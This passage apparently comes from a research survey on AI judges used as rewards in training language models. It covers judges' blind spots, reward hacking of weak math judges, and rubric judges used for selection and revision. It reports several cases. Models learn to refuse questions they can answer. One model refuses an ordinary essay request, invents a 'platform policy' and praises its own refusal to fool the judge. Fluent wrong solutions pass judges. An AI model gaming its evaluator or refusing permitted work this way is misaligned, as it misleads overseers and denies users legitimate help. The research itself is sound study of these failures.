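The judges rejected many right answers about states that no longer exist. Yue and Vance noticed this in the training data and then wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama got 187 of the former capitals and all 65 of the present-day ones right. After 120 steps with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions, including those about the Roman Empire and South Vietnam, but to only 1% of the present-day ones.

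Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for a former capital. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Llama models trained with strict judges could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", these models gave the right answer to 95% of the former-capital questions they had refused to answer.

Strictness accounts for part of the 98%. The researchers also trained models on the answer key, adding enough random rejections that the models refused as often overall. Llama then refused about half of the former capitals and Qwen about a fifth. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those twelve. The table gives the share of known former capitals that each model refused at the 35% cut.

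| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |

A second version of this test is more convincing because it removes most of the evaluator's strictness. The evaluator accepted as many answers as the answer key does, and Llama refused only 6 to 8% of ordinary test questions. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the evaluator accepted the twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. Each figure averages three runs, which ranged from 0 to 13% and from 79 to 100%. When actual judges were used at this more lenient cutoff, Llama lost 42% of the former capitals with Qwen, 38% with Mistral, 7% with OLMo and 3% with Gemma.

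The trained models also exaggerated their judges' tendencies. At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge rejected Llama's correct answers 84% of the time for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The model trained on its verdicts refused to give 89% of the former capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones.

### Why the usual numbers miss the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would raise its refusal rate by 1.5 points, which would be easy to miss. Strict judges also didn't cause more refusals in total than equally strict random rejection. Across all the test questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejection. The judges changed which questions the models refused, and neither accuracy nor the refusal rate measures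 that.

Adding judges didn't help when the cut stayed equally strict. A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single member did (for Llama's answers, an AUC of 0.90 against 0.82 to 0.87). But at the 35% cut the panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the models trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former capitals. The judges rejected the same right answers, so the vote didn't restore them. Because the panel was more accurate, it could use a less strict cut. If it had let through as many wrong answers as single judges did at a 50% cut, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers trained no model on that version.

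### Which errors spread

To compare kinds of error, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Accepting the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 0.09 |
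| Rejecting the right answers that a judge rejects | 0.26 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers on eight question types | 0.77–0.87 |

A judge's error spreads if the model can detect from the question or the form of its own answer when the error will occur. The error rate also matters. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers of one type raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points; rejecting 50% raised them by 10. The fixed reward for "I don't know" probably explains much of this, since refusing earns more reward on average once the judge accepts fewer than half of the answers of that type. It can't explain everything, because Llama stopped giving most of the former capitals when the judge rejected only four of the twelve.

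The fixed reward also makes scattered errors more dangerous than they were in the coding experiment, because "I don't know" earns 0.5 however strictly the evaluator grades answers. On NQ-open, another of the question sets, the answer key was a crude text match that rejected 37 to 39% of right answers, spread over all kinds of questions. With 38% rejected, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496 on average (ignoring false accepts), slightly less than a refusal. Llama trained on this key refused 70% of new questions and scored below the untrained model, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

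### The model's own vote as evaluator

If training barely transfers an evaluator's knowledge of individual answers, the evaluator may not need that knowledge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key, even if it was wrong. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

| Evaluator (PopQA) | Qwen score | Qwen: former capitals refused | Llama score | Llama: former capitals refused |
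| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 65.3 | | 80.7 | |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 0% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Sonnet as judge | 72.8 | 0% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Model's own vote | 71.2 | 9% | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 65.5 | 0% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 66.9 | 82% | 69.0 | 98% |

Over all six combinations of model and question set, the vote came within 0.2 points of the answer key on average (95% interval 1.1 below to 0.7 above). It did worst with Qwen on TriviaQA, 3.4 points below the key, because Qwen is overconfident there. Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a cut of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. Raising the cut to 27 fixed this. The method still needs a sample of labelled questions to find the right cut.

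The vote suits a task where the model mainly has to learn how much to trust the answers it already gives. Training with Sonnet as the judge still scored 2.0 points higher than training with the vote on average, and training with a judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher. It is also unclear how far the findings about blind spots extend beyond short factual questions. The researchers considered a second task, refusing harmful requests, but it couldn't test the effect because the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster by category.

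### Judges that accept more and more wrong answers

False accepts can cause a different kind of damage. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The reward was the judge's rescaled probability that the final answer was correct.

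The table shows the smaller model with seven judges. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start (*t* = 0.8). The model initially solved 33% of the held-out problems.

| Judge | AUC at start | *f* at start | *f* in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2% |
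| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 33% |

At the start *t* − *f* was at least 0.35 for all seven judges, so Rad and colleagues' simplified model would predict steady improvement. None of the models improved clearly. Their model treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass, whereas in practice some wrong answers pass far more easily than others, and training makes those more common. The judges' acceptance of held-out answers went up in every pairing where Wang recorded it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge it rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, although it involved no obvious trick. Wang's larger model produced this solution at step 57:

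In one math problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best of the judges, gave the solution a score of 0.82 and accepted it.

Most of the 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were similarly fluent and confident. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers and an arithmetic mistake in 54.

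A control run with true labels as the reward shows how much of the stagnation the judges caused. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it was capable of an improvement that it didn't make with any of the judges. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero (−1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy with the best judge is not evidence against that judge. The falls to 2% and 9% are evidence against the judges used in those runs, because accuracy stayed at about 32% with true labels.

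Someone who looked only at the training answers could have missed all this. With the best judge, the accuracy of the small model's training answers rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. Most of that rise came from the model's random samples increasingly matching the answers it was already most likely to give, and the same happened with true labels.

Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, a higher starting AUC went with a smaller rise in false accepts (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size alone is a poor guide. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with false-accept rates from 0.47 to 0.89. Wang also tested whether the gap in skill between judge and policy determines how quickly false accepts rise. The small model with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the 1.5-billion-parameter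 model with the 7-billion-parameter judge, yet its false accepts began rising sharply after about 17 steps instead of 45. That counts against the idea, but 12 pairings that share judges and models can't separate the two explanations statistically. The models were also very small by current standards, and the judges answered yes or no without any reasoning.

Wang's result seems to conflict with the finding that false accepts affect only the questions they occur on in training. One likely reason for the difference is the form of the answers. A model can reuse the style of a worked solution on any problem, but a wrong answer naming a capital city applies to only one question. Another likely reason is that Yue and Vance, unlike Wang, used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its behaviour before training. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty and trained Llama with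 a lenient judge, its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions dropped from 75% to 39%.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting the judge reason would fix the problem. They used general instructions that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some by reasoning first and others by giving a score directly. They then trained models on the small judges' scores and had the reference judge evaluate the results.

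| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Trained model's score from the reference judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rises, then collapses |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.860 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

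Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It did not predict which judges would stay reliable when used for training. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more closely than any other in the table, yet the model trained on its scores still learned to get top scores from it while scoring far worse with the reference judge. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

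The outputs show that the apparent success in the last two rows is misleading. Asked for 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting the response had ended, added a note praising its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the response a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help.

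The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat the baseline system about 90% of the time on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, and placed above Gemini 2.5. The small reasoning judges had thus led the model to a weakness in the reference judge that GPT-4.1 shared. The study shows that if the final check has the same weakness as the reward, a rising score can't distinguish a better model from a more deceptive one. It doesn't show that reasoning judges are worse than the others.

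### When a weak evaluator stops being enough

Formal proofs allow a cleaner measurement, because Lean can check afterwards which of the accepted proofs were valid. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) built a faster evaluator because Lean took about 420 seconds to check the 1,024 proofs in each training step. The evaluator used two language models, one to predict Lean's verdict and one to predict its error messages, and accepted a proof only if both approved. The predictions were ready after about 90 seconds. The team then kept the verdicts Lean had already returned (about 43%) and used predictions for the rest.

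They also tried two weaker evaluators. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each evaluator accepted at three points in training. It also shows how many problems the trained model solved at the first attempt after one pass through the data (about 170 steps).

| Evaluator used alongside Lean | *f*, step 25 | *f*, step 125 | *f*, step 250 | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
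| Two-stage evaluator | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Single 8B classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT, a small classifier | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The model started at 53.8% and reached 62.4% with Lean alone. Training with the two-stage evaluator therefore gave almost the same accuracy, although the evaluator's false-accept rate rose by more than half. The 8B classifier also improved the model, but by less. ModernBERT made the model worse than it had been before training, even though Lean supplied around a third of the verdicts. ModernBERT's AUC on a separate benchmark was 0.862, higher than that of most of Wang's judges, but the team ran it at a threshold where it accepted nearly everything.

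A rising *f* doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, because the mistakes that remain as a model improves may be harder to spot. But ModernBERT ended up accepting 99.6% of invalid proofs while the model being trained got worse, so reward hacking seems the more plausible explanation in that case. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the weaker evaluators, because they finished sooner, which left Lean less time to return its verdicts.

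Lean's exact verdicts helped. Training on the two-stage evaluator's predictions alone reached 59.0%. Training with Lean alone, limited to 13 seconds per proof, took as long as the combined method and reached 59.8%. Lean accepted no invalid proofs, but its false rejects followed a pattern, because valid proofs that took too long to check got no reward. Even with a limit of 60 seconds, most of the proofs that timed out and later finished checking were valid (463 of 797).

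On this evidence, a weak evaluator is not good enough when it rejects a large share of the right answers of some recognisable kind, or when its false-accept rate on the model's current outputs keeps rising. To detect the first problem before training, Yue and Vance suggest running the judge on answers that the untrained model gives almost every time and counting the rejections by kind of question. Their judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39 to 46% of all such answers. It is hard to know which kinds to count, however. When Yue and Vance sorted Llama's questions by type, capitals looked the safest of ten types, with only 18% rejected, because most of the capital questions were about familiar countries.

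The second problem appears only during training, so developers can learn little about it from a false-accept rate measured beforehand. They have to keep labelling fresh outputs with a method that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. Milikic and colleagues used Lean for this, and they suggest retraining the evaluator on Lean's verdicts between rounds, though they haven't yet tried it. Essays have no equivalent of Lean, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people discovered the deception only by reading what the model had written.

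## One rubric judge used for training, selection and revision

A judge that supplies rewards during training can also help a trained model by choosing the best of several answers, or by criticising an answer so that the model can revise it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rubric judges in all three roles on medical and scientific questions. They also measured the quality of the judges' verdicts, so their results can be used to check whether better verdicts produce better models.

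### Measuring verdicts and usefulness separately

Each question came with its own rubric. For criterion *k*, with weight *w*ₖ, the judge's verdict *z*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ / Σ max(*w*ₖ, 0).

Each pitfall in a reply lowers the numerator, while the denominator is the sum of only the positive weights. For the insulin rubric from the first section, the denominator is 10. The reply that ignores the fear of needles scores 7/10 = 0.70, the one that makes all three good points but then advises putting off insulin scores 5/10 = 0.50, and an empty reply scores 0. The earlier formula gave 0.80, 0.67 and 0.33. GRPO computes the same advantages with either formula, because each is a linear rescaling of the other.

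The researchers varied three settings of the judge. It could give either a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10. It could write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. It could assess either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. By default, the judge assessed one criterion per call and wrote a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict.

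To measure usefulness, the study trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each trained model on two tests in its subject, which gives 16 comparisons between any two settings.

Three stronger models labelled answers saved from training, and a judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the majority label. Consistency is the share of critiques that support the verdict they accompany. Stability is measured by how well five repeated calls agree and by how often a verdict stays the same when the instructions become stricter or more lenient. All the reference labels came from models, and gpt-oss-120b was one of the three labellers, audited the critiques and did the final grading. A bias in that model could therefore affect both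 sides of the comparison.

### Better training without better accuracy

Ratings trained the better model in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The two judges gave very different results:

| Judge | Ratings trained the better model | Ratings were more accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7 of 8 comparisons | 0 of 4 settings |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 comparisons | 3 of 4 settings |

Ratings helped training in settings where they made the judge less accurate, but mostly did not help where they made it more accurate. They also made critiques less consistent with verdicts in seven of the eight settings. Only stability improved in seven of the eight, and it did so on both measures.

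Ten out of 16 is weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well 23% of the time. Seven out of eight is stronger, but those eight results come from only four pairs of training conditions, because each trained model took two tests. Accuracy is also measured slightly differently for the two formats, because ratings get partial credit. A rating of 8 where the reference is 7 counts as 0.9 of a match, so a judge that rated everything 5 could never score below 0.5. Partial credit also raises the stability scores of ratings, because a shift from 6 to 7 lowers the score only a tenth as much as a flipped verdict. The safest reading is that accuracy was a poor guide to which format would train the better model.

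### Tied rewards

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results from ratings to finer rewards. GRPO reinforces answers with equal rewards equally. In the paper's example, six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs of answers (53.6%) are tied. The policy still learns from this group, because the advantages are 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. But the six are reinforced equally, even if one is much better than the rest. If a finer judge spread their rewards evenly from 0.90 down to 0.70, the best would have an advantage of 0.83 and the worst of the six 0.09.

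True-or-false verdicts cause many ties because they allow few different totals. The insulin rubric's 16 possible combinations of verdicts give only ten different rewards, while ratings from 0 to 10 give nearly 150. In the experiment, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and in seven they reduced the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal. This fits Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows learning.

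However, the study's other comparisons show that ties can't be the whole explanation. When Qwen2.5-3B gave its verdict before its critique instead of after it, ties became more common in all four settings. For the smaller model in medicine, they rose from 36.3% to 43.7% of pairs. Yet the verdict-first judge trained the better model in all eight comparisons. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, the share of tied pairs doubled from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups with no differences at all rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. But the trained model's scores hardly changed (0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench, 0.323 against 0.321 on the other medical test).

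Putting the verdict first probably helped because a weak judge that starts with a mistaken critique tends to give a verdict that matches it. Across both judges, the verdict-first order gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings.

Judging the whole rubric in one call takes less compute, but accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, ties increased in seven, and the trained model was worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The small judge also became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or midway through the list. Reordering the rubric could therefore change what a model learns.

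Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also got good results from a finer reward in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to estimate the probability that an answer met a criterion. With these probabilities as rewards, a model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With written true-or-false verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge, it rose to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. But the small judge's classifier also matched the reference labels much better than the large judge's verdicts did (0.835 against 0.609 on macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect match), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from finer scores and how much from more accurate ones.

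### Choosing, revising and searching

In the inference-time tests, Zhang and colleagues did not change the models' weights. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. The judges were gpt-oss-20b, as before, and Qwen3-30B in place of the weak Qwen2.5-3B. The baseline was a single answer from the same model.

In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* answers, the judge gives each an overall score from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer wins. Selection beat the single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and *N*. Averages over the two models, two judges and two subjects show how the gain grows, and how it compares with beam search, which applies the judge to unfinished answers:

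| Method | Average gain over a single answer (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 4 | +7.8 |
| Best of 40 | +17.2 |
| Beam search, 4 continuations, 1 kept | −0.9 |
| Beam search, 8 continuations, 2 kept | +4.9 |
| Beam search, 20 continuations, 5 kept | +10.5 |

Choosing the best of 40 gave the largest average gain, and the judge's task is relatively easy because it only has to put a good answer first. Mistakes in ordering the other 39 don't matter, and neither does a tie for first place if the tied answers are equally good. A single overrated answer can do damage, though, because it is the one selected. A larger *N* gives such an answer more chances to appear, but up to 40 the benefit of a wider choice was clearly greater. Selection also doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn to exploit the judge as it could in training.

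The judge had a large advantage because it read the same question-specific rubric that the final grader used to score the chosen answer. The gains show that the judge can apply a good rubric, but a health chatbot would first need one for every question a patient might ask. If a rubric left out something important, neither the judge nor the grader would be likely to penalise an answer for omitting it.

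Revision takes much less compute, since it needs only two calls to the judge and one new answer. In the first call, the judge reads the answer and the rubric and picks one to three items from a list of eight general faults, such as failing to address every part of the question. In the second, it writes specific criticism based on those items without seeing the rubric. The split is meant to keep the judge from simply passing on the rubric's contents. The model then rewrites its answer once.

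This raised the average score in all eight combinations, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B's criticism always helped more than gpt-oss-20b's. To guide revision, a judge must identify what is wrong with an answer, whereas ranking answers only requires scores in the right order. It is unclear how much of the gain came from finding faults. The judges were much larger than the smaller of the two models, so their criticism may have supplied facts that model lacked. The study also compared revised answers only with first attempts, not with answers revised without criticism. Nobody checked whether each revision was better before using it, so some answers may have got worse despite the higher averages.

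Beam search is the most demanding use of the judge, which must estimate how likely each unfinished answer is to become a good one. At each step, the model writes several continuations, each running to the next line break, and the search keeps only those the judge rates highest. It may therefore discard an answer that would have improved later. On science questions, Llama scored 55.1 with a single answer but only 40.5 with beam search when gpt-oss-20b was the judge and the search kept one continuation out of four. Even with 20 continuations and five kept, Llama reached only 51.0 with that judge and 54.8 with Qwen3-30B. In medicine, however, the largest search with Qwen3-30B as the judge raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 26.4 to 52.3. Over the whole experiment, beam search scored below the single answer in 7 of 24 cases, all involving Llama. At the largest setting, it also takes up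 to 600 calls to the judge per question, compared with 40 for best-of-40.

### Ranking and filtering

Best-of-*N* selection compares answers to one question. Developers also use evaluators for rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which they filter a large collection of outputs, keep those that score at or above a fixed threshold, and train a model on them. This requires scores that are comparable across tasks. Suppose an evaluator scores two poor programs for a hard task 9 and 8, and two excellent programs for an easy task 7 and 6. Even if it scores the better program higher in each pair, a threshold of 8 keeps the poor programs and discards the excellent ones.

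The Qwen Team measured both abilities in *The Verification Horizon*. Its evaluators were AI agents that inspected whole programs written from a specification, ran their own tests and gave an overall score. The team compared these scores with each program's result on the original project's test suite, on a scale from 0 to 1. It had 104 tasks and up to four programs for each. In the table, Kendall's correlation compares rankings within a task. The last two columns give the average test result of the programs that passed each cutoff, with the number of those programs in brackets.

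| Evaluator | Picked the best program | Kendall's correlation | Score of 8 or more | Score of 10 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 (139) | 0.721 (30) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 (129) | 0.795 (19) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 (133) | 0.753 (20) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 (118) | 0.719 (18) |

At the team's usual cutoff of 8, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept slightly better programs than Qwen 3.7 Plus, although it was much worse at ranking. The team concludes that ranking ability doesn't guarantee good filtering. That is true in principle, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the gap is only 0.016 and Qwen 3.7 Plus comes out ahead at cutoffs of 7, 9 and 10. The results show more clearly that the four evaluators differed a lot in ranking but very little in filtering at a cutoff of 8.

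Picking the best program more often doesn't always reduce the loss from bad picks. Revising the evaluator's instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%. But the average test score lost through wrong picks didn't fall (0.086 before, 0.089 after), because the evaluator made fewer mistakes but lost more on each one on average.

A filter must also leave enough to train on. Raising the cutoff from 8 to 10 improved the average program kept by every evaluator, but reduced the number each kept from 118–139 to 18–30. A developer with a huge supply of outputs can discard good ones and should worry mainly about false accepts, but false rejects also matter when the supply is small.

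The team tested the trade-off by fine-tuning a model on records of another model building programs. The model scored 11.4 before fine-tuning, 23.5 after training on about 9,100 records that scored at least 8, and 21.6 after training on a random sample of the same size. Training on all 19,050 records, good and bad, raised its score to 24.8. Filtering therefore seems to have helped at a fixed size, but less than doubling the data. Both differences are uncertain, because the score of the model trained on all the records moved by two to four points from one checkpoint to the next.

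According to the team, reinforcement learning instead needs a consistent ranking and enough spread between scores. If an evaluator gave every program a 2, a developer could use it to filter out all bad programs, but a model could not learn anything from it as a reward.

### Does a stronger judge train a better model?

If accuracy is a poor guide, it may not be worth paying for a stronger judge. Two studies tested this by changing the judge while keeping the questions and rubrics the same, and reached opposite conclusions.

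*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions. The QUBRIC method rewrites vague questions as specific scenarios so that a rubric can state exactly what a good answer contains. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for medical consultations and tested it on the hardest HealthBench cases. The ORBIT method generates a new rubric for each case from similar cases that have expert rubrics.

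| Study and training judge | Score after training |
| --- | --- |
| **QUBRIC** (hard prompts / creative writing / Chinese legal reasoning) | |
| No rubric training | 68.6 / 34.4 / 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 / 38.5 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 / 39.5 / 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 / 37.6 / 41.3 |
| **ORBIT** (HealthBench-Hard) | |
| No rubric training | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, the model being trained | 13.6 |
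| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.9 |

QUBRIC calls its three judges comparable, while ORBIT says stronger judges consistently train better models. Part of the disagreement is a matter of scale, because the choice of judge made about as much difference in both papers relative to the improvement from training. ORBIT's weakest judge produced 60% of the improvement that its best judge did, and the equivalent figures in QUBRIC are 55%, 63% and 74% on the three tests. Unlike in ORBIT, though, the order in QUBRIC doesn't follow the judges' strength. The smallest judge came first on two of the three tests, and Sonnet came last or joint last on all of them, even though Sonnet also graded the results.

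The range of judges probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. QUBRIC's smallest judge had 32 billion parameters, whereas ORBIT's large improvement came when going from judges of 8 billion to judges of 20 to 30 billion. ORBIT's two best judges differed by only 0.7 points, and the model trained with gpt-oss-20b had 140 training steps instead of 200. Both sets of results would make sense if a judge needs enough ability to apply the rubric and further ability adds little. The ability required doesn't seem to depend on the size of the model being trained, since the smallest judge in each study was about as large as that model.

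The rubrics may also reduce how good the judge needs to be. QUBRIC puts the knowledge needed for grading into the criterion itself. In its example, one criterion requires an answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, while another requires a scientifically accurate explanation. A judge can check the first by reading the answer, but needs to know some physics for the second. Four other judges agreed more with Claude Sonnet 4 on self-contained criteria (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on criteria that left the knowledge to the judge (0.61), though there were only 59 of the latter. By contrast, ORBIT's instructions for writing rubrics include the example criterion "Provides false reassurance about a potentially serious symptom", which requires a judge to know which symptoms are serious.

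*RAR^2* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Its method removes criteria on which the judge's verdicts are unstable or don't distinguish between answers. This helped most when the judge used little reasoning effort, beating the best alternative by 6.7% on HealthBench and 12.2% on PRBench. Better criteria seem to make up for some of a judge's weakness.

Differences in strictness, however, need not do much harm in training. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, the QUBRIC team found that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 answers and wrongly rejected none, while Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted one and rejected 13. These judges would behave very differently as a gate, but in GRPO, a judge that is equally generous to every answer in a group gives none of them an advantage.

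Closer agreement with GPT-4.1 also did not always go with better training results in ORBIT. On individual criteria, Qwen3-30B (kappa 0.42) agreed with GPT-4.1 less than Qwen3-8B (0.47) or gpt-oss-20b (0.59) did, yet training with it produced the best model. A third study, *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), found no clear order among five judges. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model once with each judge, using the same rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339. The small GPT-4o mini came first, just ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1, while Qwen3-235B came fourth. GPT-4o mini also graded this test, but the rankings were similar when a model from another developer graded it. On science questions with known answers, where the researchers trained five models per judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 came last. A judge's value in one subject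 may therefore be a poor guide to its value in another.

The judges also differed in how much they encouraged long answers. After training with gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the model's answers hit a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. Under that limit the model scored 0.208, worse than before training. With a much higher limit it scored 0.322, so whether training with this judge appears to help or hurt depends on the length limit.

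Chance may account for some of these rankings too. The same researchers tried training on the average of two judges' ratings, ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. The score was 0.314 when they ignored no answers, 0.273 when they ignored 2% and 0.330 when they ignored 5%. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% should be worse than ignoring none or 5%, and the difference between 0.273 and 0.330 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five judges in medicine.

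## Machine-written proofs: which ones mathematicians read and which are published

Training can work even when an automated judge gives many wrong verdicts, but the judge must be more accurate when mathematicians use it to choose which machine-written proofs to read. If it rejects a correct proof, people may never see the solution.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on all 700 that were still listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser tries to correct them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit and returns no answer. All three parts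 use Gemini models and work in ordinary mathematical prose, so the verifier is a model acting as a judge rather than a formal proof checker like Lean.

The team found that a model notices flaws it overlooked while writing a solution if it reads the finished solution separately from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest this may be because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

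The verifier approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to them. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, read the 212 quickly and kept 27. Specialists then examined those 27 and found that 13 resolved the problem as intended. The final grades were:

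| Grade | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not what the problem was meant to ask | 50 |
| Correct and as intended | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

The verifier's precision, the share of approved answers that are good, depends on whether "good" means technically correct or correct as intended. Of the 200 approved answers that the team could grade, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct and 13 (6.5%) were correct as intended.

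That is poor precision, but the verifier still removed 488 of the 700 problems, which cut the reading by 70%. People had to look at about 16 answers for each of the 13 successes. Without the verifier, they would have had to look at 54 problems per success.

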